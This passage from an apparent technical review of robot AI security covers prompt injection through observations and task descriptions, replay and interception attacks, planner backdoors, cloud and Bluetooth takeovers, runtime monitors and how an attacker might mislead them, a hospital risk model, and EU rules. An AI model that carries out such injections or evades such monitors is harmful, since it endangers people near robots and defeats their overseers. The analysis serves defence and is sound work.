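An investigator with only the cloud service's records would see nothing wrong in either case. Comparing those records with the robot's own would reveal both attacks, because the message one side sent would differ from the one the other side received.

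False reports can also start inside the robot. *RIPA* considers an attacker who can publish messages in the robot's internal messaging system, ROS 2, without altering the robot's program or the model. The attacker needs only a malicious program on the robot or access to the network that carries these messages. As with interception, the model receives a false description of the surroundings.

ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt these messages, but *RIPA* notes that this protection is off by default and commonly stays off. When it is off, an attacker on that network could pose as one of the robot's sensors.

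An attacker who can edit a report can also write instructions into it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) compared malicious instructions placed among a simulated robot's observations with ones placed in its task description. With one style of message, attacks with a simple goal succeeded 50% of the time by either route. Attacks with a four-step goal, such as picking something up and shutting it in a container, succeeded 25% of the time through the observations and 35% through the task description. The planner builds its list of steps from the task description, so a long instruction is more likely to stay intact there.

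Some messages worked better among the observations. The model ignored a false task placed beside the real one, but sometimes acted on the same message when it appeared as an alert in the observations. An interceptor who can edit the whole report could put each message where it works better.

In 12.5% of all runs, the robot completed both its assigned job and the attacker's. A monitor that checked only whether the assigned job was finished would have recorded these runs as successes.

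Replacing the returned order avoids these difficulties because the attacker doesn't have to manipulate the model. The attacker only needs to know the robot's command format and choose an action the robot can carry out. An authority gate on the robot could still reject the order, because it would check the order against the signed mission regardless of who sent it. This is an advantage of putting the gate on the robot instead of in the cloud, although the gate would not protect against a takeover like Laflamme's.

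### Listening, replaying and blocking

To intercept traffic, an attacker must be on the route between the robot and the service, for example on the same Wi-Fi network, on a compromised router or at a fake access point. Ordinary web encryption stops most such attackers if the robot also checks that it is connected to the right server. A robot that skips this check may set up an encrypted connection with the attacker.

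*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* lists the robot's position, planned route, battery level and observations among the things an attacker can learn just by listening to an unprotected wireless link. A burglar could use this information to find out when a security robot will be at the far end of a building.

Another attack is to record a genuine command and send it again later. An order to drive forward two metres may be safe in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon, when the robot is at the top of a staircase. A digital signature alone would not stop this, because the old command was properly signed. The robot also has to check that the message is new:

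accept(c, n) = genuine(c, n) ∧ (n > n_last)

where c is the command, n is a number that increases with every message, and n_last is the highest number the robot has accepted so far. The signature has to cover the number as well as the command, or the attacker could attach a fresh number to an old order.

Gong and colleagues describe Net-GPT, a 2023 system in which an attacker intercepting traffic between a robot and its remote control station uses a language model to write messages that fit the exchange so far. This keeps the hijacked session going. It also makes odd-looking traffic, which might once have exposed the attacker, a poor warning sign.

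None of these measures prevents an attacker from blocking the link, so a robot that relies on a cloud model needs a safe way to behave when the connection is lost. A vacuum can stop, but a drone has to land using only its onboard computer. Signatures also don't help once an intruder has root access to the robot's computer, because the intruder can use the signing key stored there to sign false reports.

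## How the five attacks differ in access, detectability and consequence

The table compares nine cases by the access the attacker needed, how easily someone would notice the attack, and what it did. "Found before use" refers to whether a manufacturer's own tests could reveal the weakness. The detection entries are judgements based on how each attack works, because few of the studies measured detection.

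| Attack and case | Attacker's position | Knowledge or credentials | Timing | Found before use | Noticed during use | Traced afterwards | Worst effect shown | Duration | Machines reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning: planner backdoor | Supply chain, then anyone who can add a word to a request | Training data or training access, plus the model's weights | Before deployment, with a later trigger | Hard | Only once triggered | Possible if requests are logged | Arm used a toy knife on a toy hand | Until someone replaces the soft prompt | One |
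| Adversarial input: ANNIE | Inside the camera, the robot's memory or its image link | Full knowledge of the policy | During use | Needs specialist tests | Hard if the motion stays smooth | Only with saved images | Arm turned a knife towards a person | While the images are altered | One |
| Command injection: CHAI signs | Anywhere in the camera's view | The model's outputs and standing instructions | During use | Easy | Visible but easy to overlook | Only with saved images | Simulated drone landed on a roof strewn with debris | While the sign is up | One at a time |
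| Command injection: people without authority | Within earshot, or able to type to the robot | None | During use | Easy | Audible but often unremarkable | The words, but often not the speaker | Robot dog behaved aggressively | Usually one conversation | One |
| API abuse: Reachy Mini | Same network, or a program on the host | No password | During use | Easy | Depends how subtle the change is | The new file remains | Robot answered in another language | Past a restart | One |
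| API abuse: Shark | Anywhere on the internet | Certificate copied from one vacuum | During use | Easy with two vacuums | Hard for owners, easier for the maker | Cloud records, if kept | Remote steering and live video | Until the cloud fix | One controlled, 673,816 possibly exposed |
| API abuse: Energize Lab | Anywhere on the internet | No account for some files | During use | Easy for the open files | Hard for a child or parent | Not from the toy alone | Robot gave coercive commands | Until someone undoes the changes | One altered, a fleet's conversations exposed |
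| Network attack: Unitree G1 | Bluetooth range | The robot's key, which any account could get until July 2026 | During use | Needs specialist tests | Hard until it moves oddly | Robot's own logs are unreliable | Full control of the movement computer | Possibly past a restart | Two |
| Network attack: Vision 60 | On the robot's Wi-Fi | No login beyond the Wi-Fi | During use | Easy | Lockout obvious, second session hidden | Not reported | Access to steering and emergency stop, with no trial reported | While connected | None reported |

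### Who gained the most control

In these cases, the attackers who needed to know least about the robot's AI often gained the most control. ANNIE required full knowledge of the policy, but its recorded attacks produced the dangerous movement in only four of ten hardware trials. The attacks on the Shark vacuum and the Unitree G1 required no knowledge of a model. An attacker with a valid certificate or root access can send the command directly instead of trying to influence a model's decision.

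Attacks through signs and speech fit the pattern less well. They can work on a model the attacker barely understands, but they usually limit the attacker to what that model is allowed to do. The cases are also not a random sample, so the pattern may not hold for robots in general.

Some of the weaknesses that would have been easiest to find before sale, such as the Shark permission error, are among the hardest to notice in use. By contrast, ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor planted by poisoning, but people are likely to notice an arm that reaches for a knife, even if they blame a fault. A clean test report is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, though it is good evidence that a login page is secure.

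Tracing an attack afterwards usually depends on information stored where the attacker couldn't alter it. After a full takeover, when the robot's own logs matter most, they are least reliable.

How long an attack lasts depends mainly on what the attacker changed. Altered images work only while the attacker keeps supplying them, but a poisoned soft prompt or a rewritten personality keeps working after the attacker stops.

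So far, the physically dangerous attacks have mostly involved single machines, the robot arms with knives in laboratories, while the attacks on whole fleets have mostly involved vacuums and talking toys. Hookii's robot lawnmowers come closest to combining danger and scale. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that all of the company's mowers shared one set of credentials, which, together with a poorly protected message server, exposed 267 connected machines. The researchers confirmed that they could send commands to any mower in the fleet, but they do not report making a customer's mower move.

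### What researchers study and what databases record

Academic papers and vulnerability databases point to very different problem areas. Liu and colleagues counted the studies that covered each part of an embodied system. A study can appear in several rows because an attack may, for example, enter through the camera and end in a corrupted action.

| Part of the system | Attack studies (of 58) | Defence studies (of 61) |
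|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Text and other meaningful content in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

Half of the attack studies cover perception, and only about a tenth cover middleware and networks. Defence research on middleware and networks is even scarcer, with two studies. Most defence research focuses on checking actions just before the robot carries them out. Liu and colleagues think this makes engineering sense but warn that a check on the next action can miss a false memory or a forged description of the room.

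The low count for network attacks is partly a result of the survey's scope. Because it focuses on foundation models, it does not cover all conventional robot-security research. Only five of its 58 attack studies are in its category for infrastructure work that may not centre on such a model. A survey of robot hacking in general would have a very different distribution.

The second count comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference. On 2 December 2026 it launched a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, of 1,134 weaknesses the group assessed, an attacker could exploit 897 (79%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware. Most of the remaining 229 probably require an attacker who can already run a program on the machine.

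Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79% mostly describes other systems. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 (65%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, or just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety, though it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a record of attacks.

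The article does not explain how the group selected or assessed the records, so it is hard to know how far to trust the percentages. The group also has ties to VicOne, a company that sells robot security. VicOne helped build the database, and a profile on CTFtime, a website for hacking competitions, describes the group's Robotic Hacking Village as organised by the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7. VicOne benefits if robots look easy to attack from a distance, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

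The counts of six network studies and 897 flaws measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that researchers are looking in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues counted studies by the parts of a system they cover. The database counted flaws by how close an attacker has to be, so the 897 could include both an unprotected settings page and a broken Bluetooth link. The comparison does suggest that missing logins deserve more academic attention than they get, but it doesn't show how much more.

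Neither count measures risk either. For any kind of attack, the expected harm over a year is

harm = attempts × chance of success × average harm per success

and a count of papers or records is not an estimate of any of the three. Papers favour whatever is easy to study. A researcher can download a public VLA and test thousands of altered images in a simulator, whereas a network attack may mean buying a humanoid, taking it apart and negotiating with its maker.

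Vulnerability records have the opposite bias. A typical record names a product, the affected versions and sometimes a fix. This format works for a missing password check but not for a vision-language model that follows instructions on signs, because there is no faulty line of code and many products may use the same model. A record for CHAI would have to list every robot that runs a similar model, and it isn't clear that any software update would fix the problem.

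Counting records also gives every flaw the same weight. The Shark permission error may have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums, but it would add only one to the total. A database that relied on CVE, the main public catalogue, would miss all 38 flaws that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found in three consumer robots. They chose not to request CVE entries because they think CVE does little to get products fixed.

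### Attacks outside the laboratory

Every case in the table comes from researchers. That leaves open whether anybody uses such attacks to do harm.

In at least one well-known case of malicious use, the attackers did not need to deceive an AI model. Australia's ABC News reported in October 2024 that strangers had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities that May and shouted racist abuse at people through the speakers.

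The lawnmower study found that an outside computer had been connected to Hookii's message server for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. The study does not identify the computer, which might have belonged to a thief or another researcher, or been running a customer's home automation system. Still, the connection shows that someone outside the study could have been collecting the fleet's data for weeks.

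*Hacking Embodied AI*, from the security company Recorded Future, cites demonstrations by researchers, including Bluetooth hijacking and robots that infect their neighbours. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. That prediction fits the table, where a credential or a weak cloud service gave far more reach than a carefully designed image, so a criminal who wants to compromise many machines has little reason to start with the image, which is the harder method.

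The small number of known incidents is weak evidence that attacks are rare, since owners can easily mistake one for a fault.

### How much skill AI tools replace

Several attacks in the table need no password, but someone still had to discover the flaw. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI has made finding flaws much easier. In March 2026 they published tests of CAI, an open-source AI tool for finding security flaws, on the Hookii mower, a Hypershell powered exoskeleton and a HOBOT window-cleaning robot. They gave the tool only each product's name, and it searched for flaws while a human operator supervised.

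The researchers found 9 flaws in the mower, 12 in the exoskeleton and 17 in the window cleaner, and rated 30 of the 38 as critical or high in severity. They ran 16 commands on the window cleaner without logging in, including ones that control its motors. They say an attacker in Bluetooth range could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window, but they inferred this from the access they had and do not report making a robot fall.

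The tool needed about seven hours for all three robots, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. That would make it nearly five times as fast, but the researchers say the times are approximate and not controlled measurements. According to the study's summary, finding the flaws would previously have taken months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with the 33-hour estimate.

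According to a table note, a separate human team assessed the exoskeleton without relying on the tool and got similar results in about five hours. So these robots were probably easy to break into with or without AI. All three had basic authentication failures, which are among the first things a professional tester would look for.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and sells a defence product for robots called the Robot Immune System. They conclude that robots need AI-based defences and propose developing that product to provide them. IOActive's account of three insecure consumer robots does not independently confirm the findings, because it describes the same assessments and an IOActive researcher co-wrote the study.

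The study also does not support its introduction's claim that "anyone" can now hack a robot. Experienced robot hackers ran the tool, guided it and stepped in when a test could have affected a manufacturer's cloud service, and the study does not separate the tool's contribution from theirs. A better test would give the same tool to people with no security training and count how many of the 38 flaws they find.

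Even so, the claim is more plausible at the end of 2026 than it was in March. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model developed working attacks in tests, including two on previously unknown flaws. OpenAI responded by limiting the model's security work to reviewing and patching code. This may slow a casual attacker, but the restriction does not cover other companies' models.

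When planning a robot's security, it is sensible to assume that a lack of expertise won't stop attackers from exploiting missing logins and shared passwords. But AI cannot put an attacker within Bluetooth range of a humanoid or get a poisoned demonstration into a company's private training data. The tests also covered only conventional software flaws, so they don't show whether AI tools make it easier to poison a model or design an adversarial patch.

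Using AI to search for more flaws will also distort the vulnerability databases further. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures in the CVE catalogue doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely. If records of robot vulnerabilities rise in the same way next year, the most likely explanation will be that more people and programs were looking for flaws that already existed.

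### When every part works

A more basic objection is that sorting attacks into five kinds misses the main problem. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, argue that many failures come from mismatches between a robot's components, and not from a weakness in any one of them. They describe a robot with three layers, each of which solves its own problem:

g* = the goal g that maximises U(g | x)

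τ* = the path τ that minimises J_plan(τ | g*, ŝ)

u* = the motor commands u that minimise J_ctrl(u | τ*, ŝ)

Here x is the instruction and ŝ is the robot's estimate of the current situation. The language model chooses the goal that best fits the instruction, as scored by U. The planner chooses the path with the lowest cost J_plan, such as the shortest time. The controller then chooses the motor commands with the lowest cost J_ctrl, which usually means following the path as closely as possible. The result can be dangerous even when all three succeed, because each layer passes on only part of its information.

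Suppose an owner asks a robot to pass a glass quickly. A gripper with two fingers can hold the glass while lifting it only if

m(9.8 + a) ≤ 2μF

where m is the mass of the glass, a is its upward acceleration, μ is the friction between glass and finger, and F is the force from each finger. With a 0.3 kg glass, a friction of 0.3 and a gentle 6 newtons from each finger, a can be at most 2.2 m/s². The planner knows that the owner is in a hurry and asks for 3 m/s². The controller follows the path perfectly and the glass falls. The language model understood the request, the planner found a fast path and the controller made no error, but nobody had told the planner how weak the grip was.

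Timing can cause a similar failure. Language models reason slowly, while a controller may update many times a second. If a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and gets a new plan every two seconds, it can travel three metres between plans. A plan that was right when the model made it won't account for a child who steps into the robot's path one second later.

Ma and colleagues are right that testing each component separately would miss these accidents, and that safety limits in the controller can't correct a bad goal, such as the wrong nurse station in the hospital example.

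The survey draws on examples, benchmarks and other studies, many of them in simulation. It does not show how common such failures are or estimate what share of real accidents comes from mismatches. Much of it also sorts attacks into familiar types, such as jailbreaks, backdoors and false sensor signals, so the types are useful even there.

The objection seems to be about a different question. The five categories describe how an attacker gets in, but a robot that resisted all five kinds of attack could still drop the glass. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish security, which concerns deliberate attacks, from safety, which also covers honest mistakes.

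An attacker can deliberately exploit a mismatch between a robot's speed and its grip. If the robot is holding a glass weakly, a visitor who wants the glass broken could tell it to hurry. This is command injection if the visitor has no authority over the robot, and it uses the same entry point as any other spoken command. It is hard to stop because the words are harmless in themselves, the goal is reasonable and every component works as intended. Sorting attacks by entry point helps to decide who may speak to the robot, but discovering that "hurry" is dangerous when the grip is weak requires testing the whole machine.

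### One chain through three categories

A single attack can also combine categories. Liu and colleagues recommend recording such an attack as a chain from entry to consequence, and the Unitree G1 shows why. Suppose that, before July 2026, an attacker had wanted lasting influence over a G1 that used a VLA to handle objects.

| Step | Kind of attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Get the robot's key from a cloud service that doesn't check ownership | API abuse | Laflamme did this |
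| Use the key over Bluetooth to take over the robot's computer | Network attack | Laflamme did this |
| Replace the robot's model with a copy that has a backdoor | Poisoning | Not shown, but control of the computer should allow it if the model is stored there |
| Wait until an everyday object sets off the backdoor | Trigger for the poisoned model | Other researchers showed this on robot arms |

Nobody has demonstrated the whole chain. The first two steps worked on real robots, and the last worked on different machines with different models. The third step is the least certain, because the attacker would need a backdoored model that runs on that robot and still performs its normal tasks well.

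Combining a network attack with a poisoned model, if it worked, would give the attacker the quick entry of the first and the persistence of the second. The attacker would need to be near the robot only once. Months later, a mug on a table could trigger a harmful movement, with no radio signal to detect and nobody else in the room.

The chain would also make the repair harder. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, the attack starts at the boundary for networks and external services, which includes the cloud service and the Bluetooth link. But neither the ownership check that Unitree added to its cloud service nor its September firmware would necessarily replace a model that an intruder had already changed. An owner who installed the update and saw the Bluetooth flaw listed as fixed would have good reason to think the robot was safe, even though the backdoor could still be there.

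## Which defences to put first

An owner could break an attack chain like the one described for the Unitree G1 at several points, but few owners can afford every defence at once. A rough estimate of risk helps to decide where to start. For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

R = N × p × s × m × h

N is the number of robots that one attack can reach, and p is the chance that somebody with the necessary access tries it during the year. The chance that the attack works is s, the chance that nobody stops it in time is m, and the average harm on each robot is h. A defence's value is the total risk it removes for each euro it costs:

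V = (total R before − total R after) / cost

Authentication mainly lowers s, a runtime monitor lowers m, a limit on motor force lowers h, and dividing a fleet into isolated groups lowers N. Because risk is the product of these factors, halving any one of them halves the risk, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easiest to reduce.

### A hospital fleet with invented figures

Suppose a hospital has 100 wheeled robots that deliver medicine. They all run the same model and take orders through the manufacturer's cloud service. All numbers in this example are invented, and harm, including injuries, is measured in thousands of euros.

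| Attack | Robots reached (N) | Chance of an attempt (p) | Chance it works (s) | Chance nobody stops it (m) | Harm per robot (h) | Yearly risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of the shared model | 100 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 200 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch in a corridor | 2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 |
| Visitor redirects deliveries | 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 12 |
| API abuse through the cloud | 100 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50 | 160 |
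| Network takeover from nearby | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 200 | 40 |

The total is 232, or €232,000 a year. The next table compares five defences by the share of each risk they would remove. Source labelling here includes software that enforces the labels, such as AuthGuard-R's authority gate.

| Defence | Yearly cost | Poisoning | Patch | Visitor | API abuse | Network | Risk removed | Value per euro |
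|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and updates | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 152 | 7.6 |
| Independent hardware stop | 20 | 20% | 25% | 0% | 15% | 30% | 40.1 | 2.0 |
| Model provenance checks | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9 | 1.8 |
| Runtime monitors | 30 | 40% | 50% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 52.2 | 1.7 |
| Source labelling | 10 | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 9 | 0.9 |

Authentication ranks first by a wide margin because one permission error in the cloud exposes all 100 robots. Source labelling costs slightly more than it saves. The monitors and the hardware stop don't prevent the visitor from sending a robot to the wrong nurse station, because the movement itself is safe.

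The order reverses if a misplaced delivery causes €200,000 of harm instead of €20,000, perhaps because the robots carry urgent drugs. It also reverses if the manufacturer has already corrected its cloud permissions, which lowers the chance that API abuse works from 0.8 to 0.05.

| Defence | Original value | Wrong delivery does more harm | Cloud already secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and updates | 7.6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
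| Independent hardware stop | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Model provenance checks | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Runtime monitors | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Source labelling | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

Source labelling moves from last place to first once a wrong delivery costs more than about €169,000. If the cloud is secure, provenance checks rank above authentication, but the difference (1.8 against 1.6) is too small to mean much with inputs this rough.

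The hospital can find out both facts by asking its pharmacists what a missed delivery does to a patient, and asking the manufacturer to show that one robot's certificate cannot be used to command another. The chance of a poisoning attempt is much harder to estimate, because nobody has reported a poisoned robot in the field. If that chance were 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 500, provenance checks would be worth €18 for each euro spent.

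Defences also overlap. Once the hospital has paid for authentication, the remaining risk is 80, and the hardware stop is worth only 0.7 per euro because fewer robots are hijacked. Provenance checks are still worth 1.8 per euro because they reduce a risk that authentication does not.

A hospital still has reason to include the hardware stop. An average gives a small chance of a death the same weight as frequent minor losses, and few hospitals would accept that. A sensible approach would be to require a stop on any robot strong enough to injure someone, and use the estimate to rank the other defences.

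### What each defence covers

The grid below covers attacks in general, including ones that cause dangerous movement, so it credits monitors with more than the hospital example did.

| Defence | Poisoning | Adversarial input | Command injection | API abuse | Network attack | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication and updates | Only if the attacker swaps the model remotely | Only if the attacker alters images in transit | Typed commands, not signs or speech | Yes | Yes | A stolen credential or a malicious update |
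| Source labelling | No | No | Yes, if software enforces the labels | Orders outside the signed mission | Forged orders, but not a takeover | Root access, or a mission that is too broad |
| Model provenance checks | Yes | No | No | No | A swapped model, if the checks are repeated | A trusted supplier with poisoned data, or root access |
| Runtime monitor | Dangerous movements | Dangerous movements | Dangerous movements | Dangerous movements | Until the attacker controls its computer | Root access or false sensor data |
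| Independent hardware stop | Limits injury | Limits injury | Limits injury | Limits injury | Limits injury | A safety controller that the attacker can reach |

An attacker with root access to the robot's computer can disable three of the five defences at once, if those three run on that computer. The hospital example does not account for this.

Some harm involves no movement. Li and colleagues include privacy breaches from a robot's leaked memory in their summary of dangers. Neither a monitor that checks movements nor a hardware stop would detect someone copying patients' names from a delivery robot.

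### Guard the action or secure the interface

Most researchers have focused on the last step before the robot moves. Liu and colleagues found 1.6 defence studies for every attack study on action and tool interfaces and 3.6 for execution control, but only 0.33 for networks and middleware.

The argument for guarding the action is that a poisoned model, a patch, a note and a stolen certificate can each injure someone only by making the robot move, so one check on its movements can catch all four. That check can also catch harmful movements with causes nobody has thought of, and mistakes such as lifting a glass too fast. Liu and colleagues consider the action the only place where an outside check can be enforced in a VLA, which has no written plan. Huang and colleagues add that whether a command is harmful depends on the robot's surroundings, which a filter on the original words cannot take into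 account.

One argument for securing the interfaces first is that the worst flaws are easy to exploit and to fix, and changing a setting costs less than buying and tuning a monitor. SharkNinja corrected permissions on its own servers without touching the vacuums. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) describes an older example in MiR's mobile robots, which exposed their internal control software on every wired and wireless connection. According to the entry, a bad set-up caused the problem, and configuring the software properly would reduce it.

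The shortage of research on network defences is a weak objection to this position, partly because the survey's scope is narrow. Logins, encryption and permission checks are also mature technologies, so manufacturers can install them without waiting for new research, and the remaining work is mostly engineering and paying for it.

Each side is right about something the other would miss. Securing the cloud doesn't stop an attack that uses a sign on a wall. A movement check can miss a forged description of the room, and Liu and colleagues warn that relying on this check alone can cause more false stops. An interface also has to stay secure as new features are added over the years, while a good force limit keeps working even if one of those features contains a mistake.

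For a connected fleet, the better first step is to secure the interfaces. An action check gives no protection against attackers who can take over the computer it runs on, whereas a login works with or without an action check. For a single powerful arm with no network connection, the main dangers come from the model and from people near the arm, so the money should go to the action check.

### What runtime monitors achieve and cost

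*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that corrects a VLA's movements instead of just stopping them. It finds the objects in the camera image, measures their distance and works out from the VLA's own attention which object the robot is trying to reach. Everything else counts as an obstacle. Filters of this kind typically choose the movement a closest to the proposed movement a₀:

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² subject to ḋᵢ ≥ −k dᵢ for every obstacle i

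Here dᵢ is the distance left before the arm enters the safety margin around obstacle i, ḋᵢ is how fast that distance is changing, and k sets how fast the arm may approach at a given distance. If k is 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 20 cm per second when it has 10 cm left, and up to 2 cm per second when it has 1 cm left. The arm therefore slows down smoothly instead of halting whenever something is nearby.

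In tests with fixed obstacles, the VLA had far fewer collisions with the filter than without it. The filter added 49.3 milliseconds to each step. The robot chooses 20 movements a second, which allows 50 milliseconds for each, and the VLA itself needs about 30. The robot reportedly kept its pace, but the filter leaves almost no time for the VLA unless the two computations overlap.

An attacker might be able to exploit the filter's use of the VLA's attention. If a patch or a backdoor made the model attend to a person's hand, the filter might treat the hand as the target and drop it from the list of obstacles. The obstacle tests do not show whether this would happen. A filter that took its target from the operator's signed mission would be harder to mislead, although it would still have to recognise the target in the image.

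False stops matter as much as collisions. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors and attaches them to robot policies in a simulator. The monitors' intervention rate was 0.5% or less on every task, with no loss of task success. Some interventions were presumably justified, so the false-intervention rate should be lower still. However, the safety layer itself logged the rule violations in most of the tests, and only one controlled pouring experiment was checked independently.

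Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance in a large fleet. If the hospital's 100 robots each made 50 trips a day and a monitor wrongly stopped 0.5% of those trips, staff would have to deal with 25 stops every day.

PROTEA, which checks written plans, reports all three measures. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its step-by-step method caught 92.4% of harmful plans, but about one in five of its alarms was false. It took about 25 seconds per plan, which may be tolerable before a robot sets off but not while it is moving.

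The distance a robot needs to stop after a hazard appears is

distance = v t + v² / 2b

where v is its speed, t is the monitor's delay and b is its braking rate. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 2 m/s² needs about 64 cm with a delay of 49.3 milliseconds. If the monitor has to wait two seconds for a language model, the robot needs about 3.6 metres. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent diagnosing a problem can cause the very collision the monitor is meant to prevent. It also describes a faster method that compares the robot's state and the movement of objects with successful demonstrations, and raises an alarm in under 100 milliseconds.

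Speed claims need care because they may leave out the slow parts of a defence. *GARV* (2026) timed RoboGuard's check of a robot's plan at 0.54 milliseconds on average. The average rose to 0.69 milliseconds when the plan included intermediate steps that the short version had left out. These times exclude calling the language models, adding the intermediate steps and building the checker. They come from 28 cases, each timed once.

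Liu and colleagues suggest combining fast and slow monitors. Simple checks on distance and force would run on every movement, while a language model would review the robot's behaviour less often, or sooner if something looked odd. This would suit the delivery robot, which must react immediately to a person in its path but can wait a few seconds to find out whether it is going to the right station.

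A correct alarm can also be useless if help comes too late, as it often did in the patch tests by Wu and colleagues. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a simulated robot to the state it was in when an alarm sounded and compares what happens after different responses. It credits a monitor only if acting on its alarm leaves the robot better off, which makes it a better test than counting correct predictions.

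*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for people and robots working together, with computer-checked proofs that, under its own definition of risk, it never lets an unsafe action continue and never intervenes more than necessary. The proofs describe the same code that runs, which avoids errors from translating a proven design into a separate program. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot, and the proofs do not guarantee that its inputs are accurate. If an attacker hides a person from the sensors, the monitor will let the robot hit that person, even though it is working as proven.

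A buyer should therefore ask how much harm a monitor prevents, how often it wrongly stops the robot, how long it takes and whether the robot can finish its job afterwards. Liu and colleagues would also ask how independent the monitor is of the planner.

### A stop that the main computer cannot override

On a delivery robot, an independent stop could be a scanner that detects people and a separate safety controller that cuts power to the wheels. The main computer could not cancel the stop. Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot, so an independent stop suits a hospital fleet well.

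A safety controller can have flaws of its own. A ReleaseAlert list covering MiR's robots includes a flaw involving the safety controller's password, rated 9.8 out of 10. The hospital could require a physical key or a cable connection for any change to the controller.

A hardware stop also can't distinguish a stolen delivery from a real one, and anyone who can press the button can take a robot out of service. In the risk formula, it mostly lowers h, the harm per robot, and leaves the other factors unchanged.

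### Severity scores that count injuries

A hospital deciding which robot flaws to fix first needs more than a base severity score. As the Reachy Mini and Shark cases showed, that score leaves out where a robot works and how many other robots share its flaw. It also leaves out how likely anyone is to try to exploit the flaw.

FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS, 2023), covers safety in two separate places. One is an optional label that a manufacturer or other supplier can use to rate a flaw's safety impact as "present" or "negligible". "Present" means that the flaw could predictably cause major injuries to at least one person, or worse. The label never changes the score. A missing label does not mean that the flaw is safe, which matters for the Vision 60 because INCIBE left this rating undefined for the robot's open control interface.

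The user's own assessment does change the score. A hospital that runs the robot near patients can replace the ordinary rating for effects on other systems with a "safety" value, the highest available. A laboratory that keeps the same robot inside a cage could reasonably omit the safety value. The hospital has to make this assessment itself, because the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) supplies only base scores, which don't include a safety assessment.

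Neither option accounts for how many machines an attack affects. FIRST lists the number of customers affected and threats to life among the factors that users may need to consider outside CVSS. CVSS 4.0 has an optional label for attacks that can be automated across many targets, including self-spreading attacks, but it does not affect the score.

Five years before CVSS version 4.0, robot specialists Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) proposed a different system in *Towards an Open Standard for Assessing the Severity of Robot Security Vulnerabilities*. They argued that CVSS could not capture the severity of robot flaws because robots rely on security to keep people safe. Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System adds the robot's safety, downstream effects, flaws in third-party software libraries, and how long a flaw has been public or exposed on the internet.

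Building safety into the score prevents suppliers from skipping it, as they can with an optional label, but someone then has to judge the danger without knowing where each customer will use the robot. The robot-specific score came from a group at Alias Robotics and IOActive, two companies that sell security work. The public entries for the Unitree and Ghost Robotics flaws still use CVSS. A hospital would probably do better to fill in the safety value in CVSS 4.0 and multiply by the size of its fleet than to wait for every supplier to adopt a robot-specific score.

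### What standards and EU law require

Some of these defences are becoming legal duties in the European Union. These are the main dates as they stood in early December 2026.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
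| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for adding requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation |

The essential requirements of the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, include protection against corruption, the safety and reliability of control systems, and stopping, according to Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). According to Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, machines sold from 20 January 2027 must identify the software they need to operate safely and record every intervention in it, including authorised ones.

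Such a record would help to trace an intruder who replaced a robot's safety software, provided the intruder could not erase it. It would show nothing after an attack that used a sign or a spoken command, because those attacks don't change any software. It would also not reveal a model that was poisoned before the robot left the factory.

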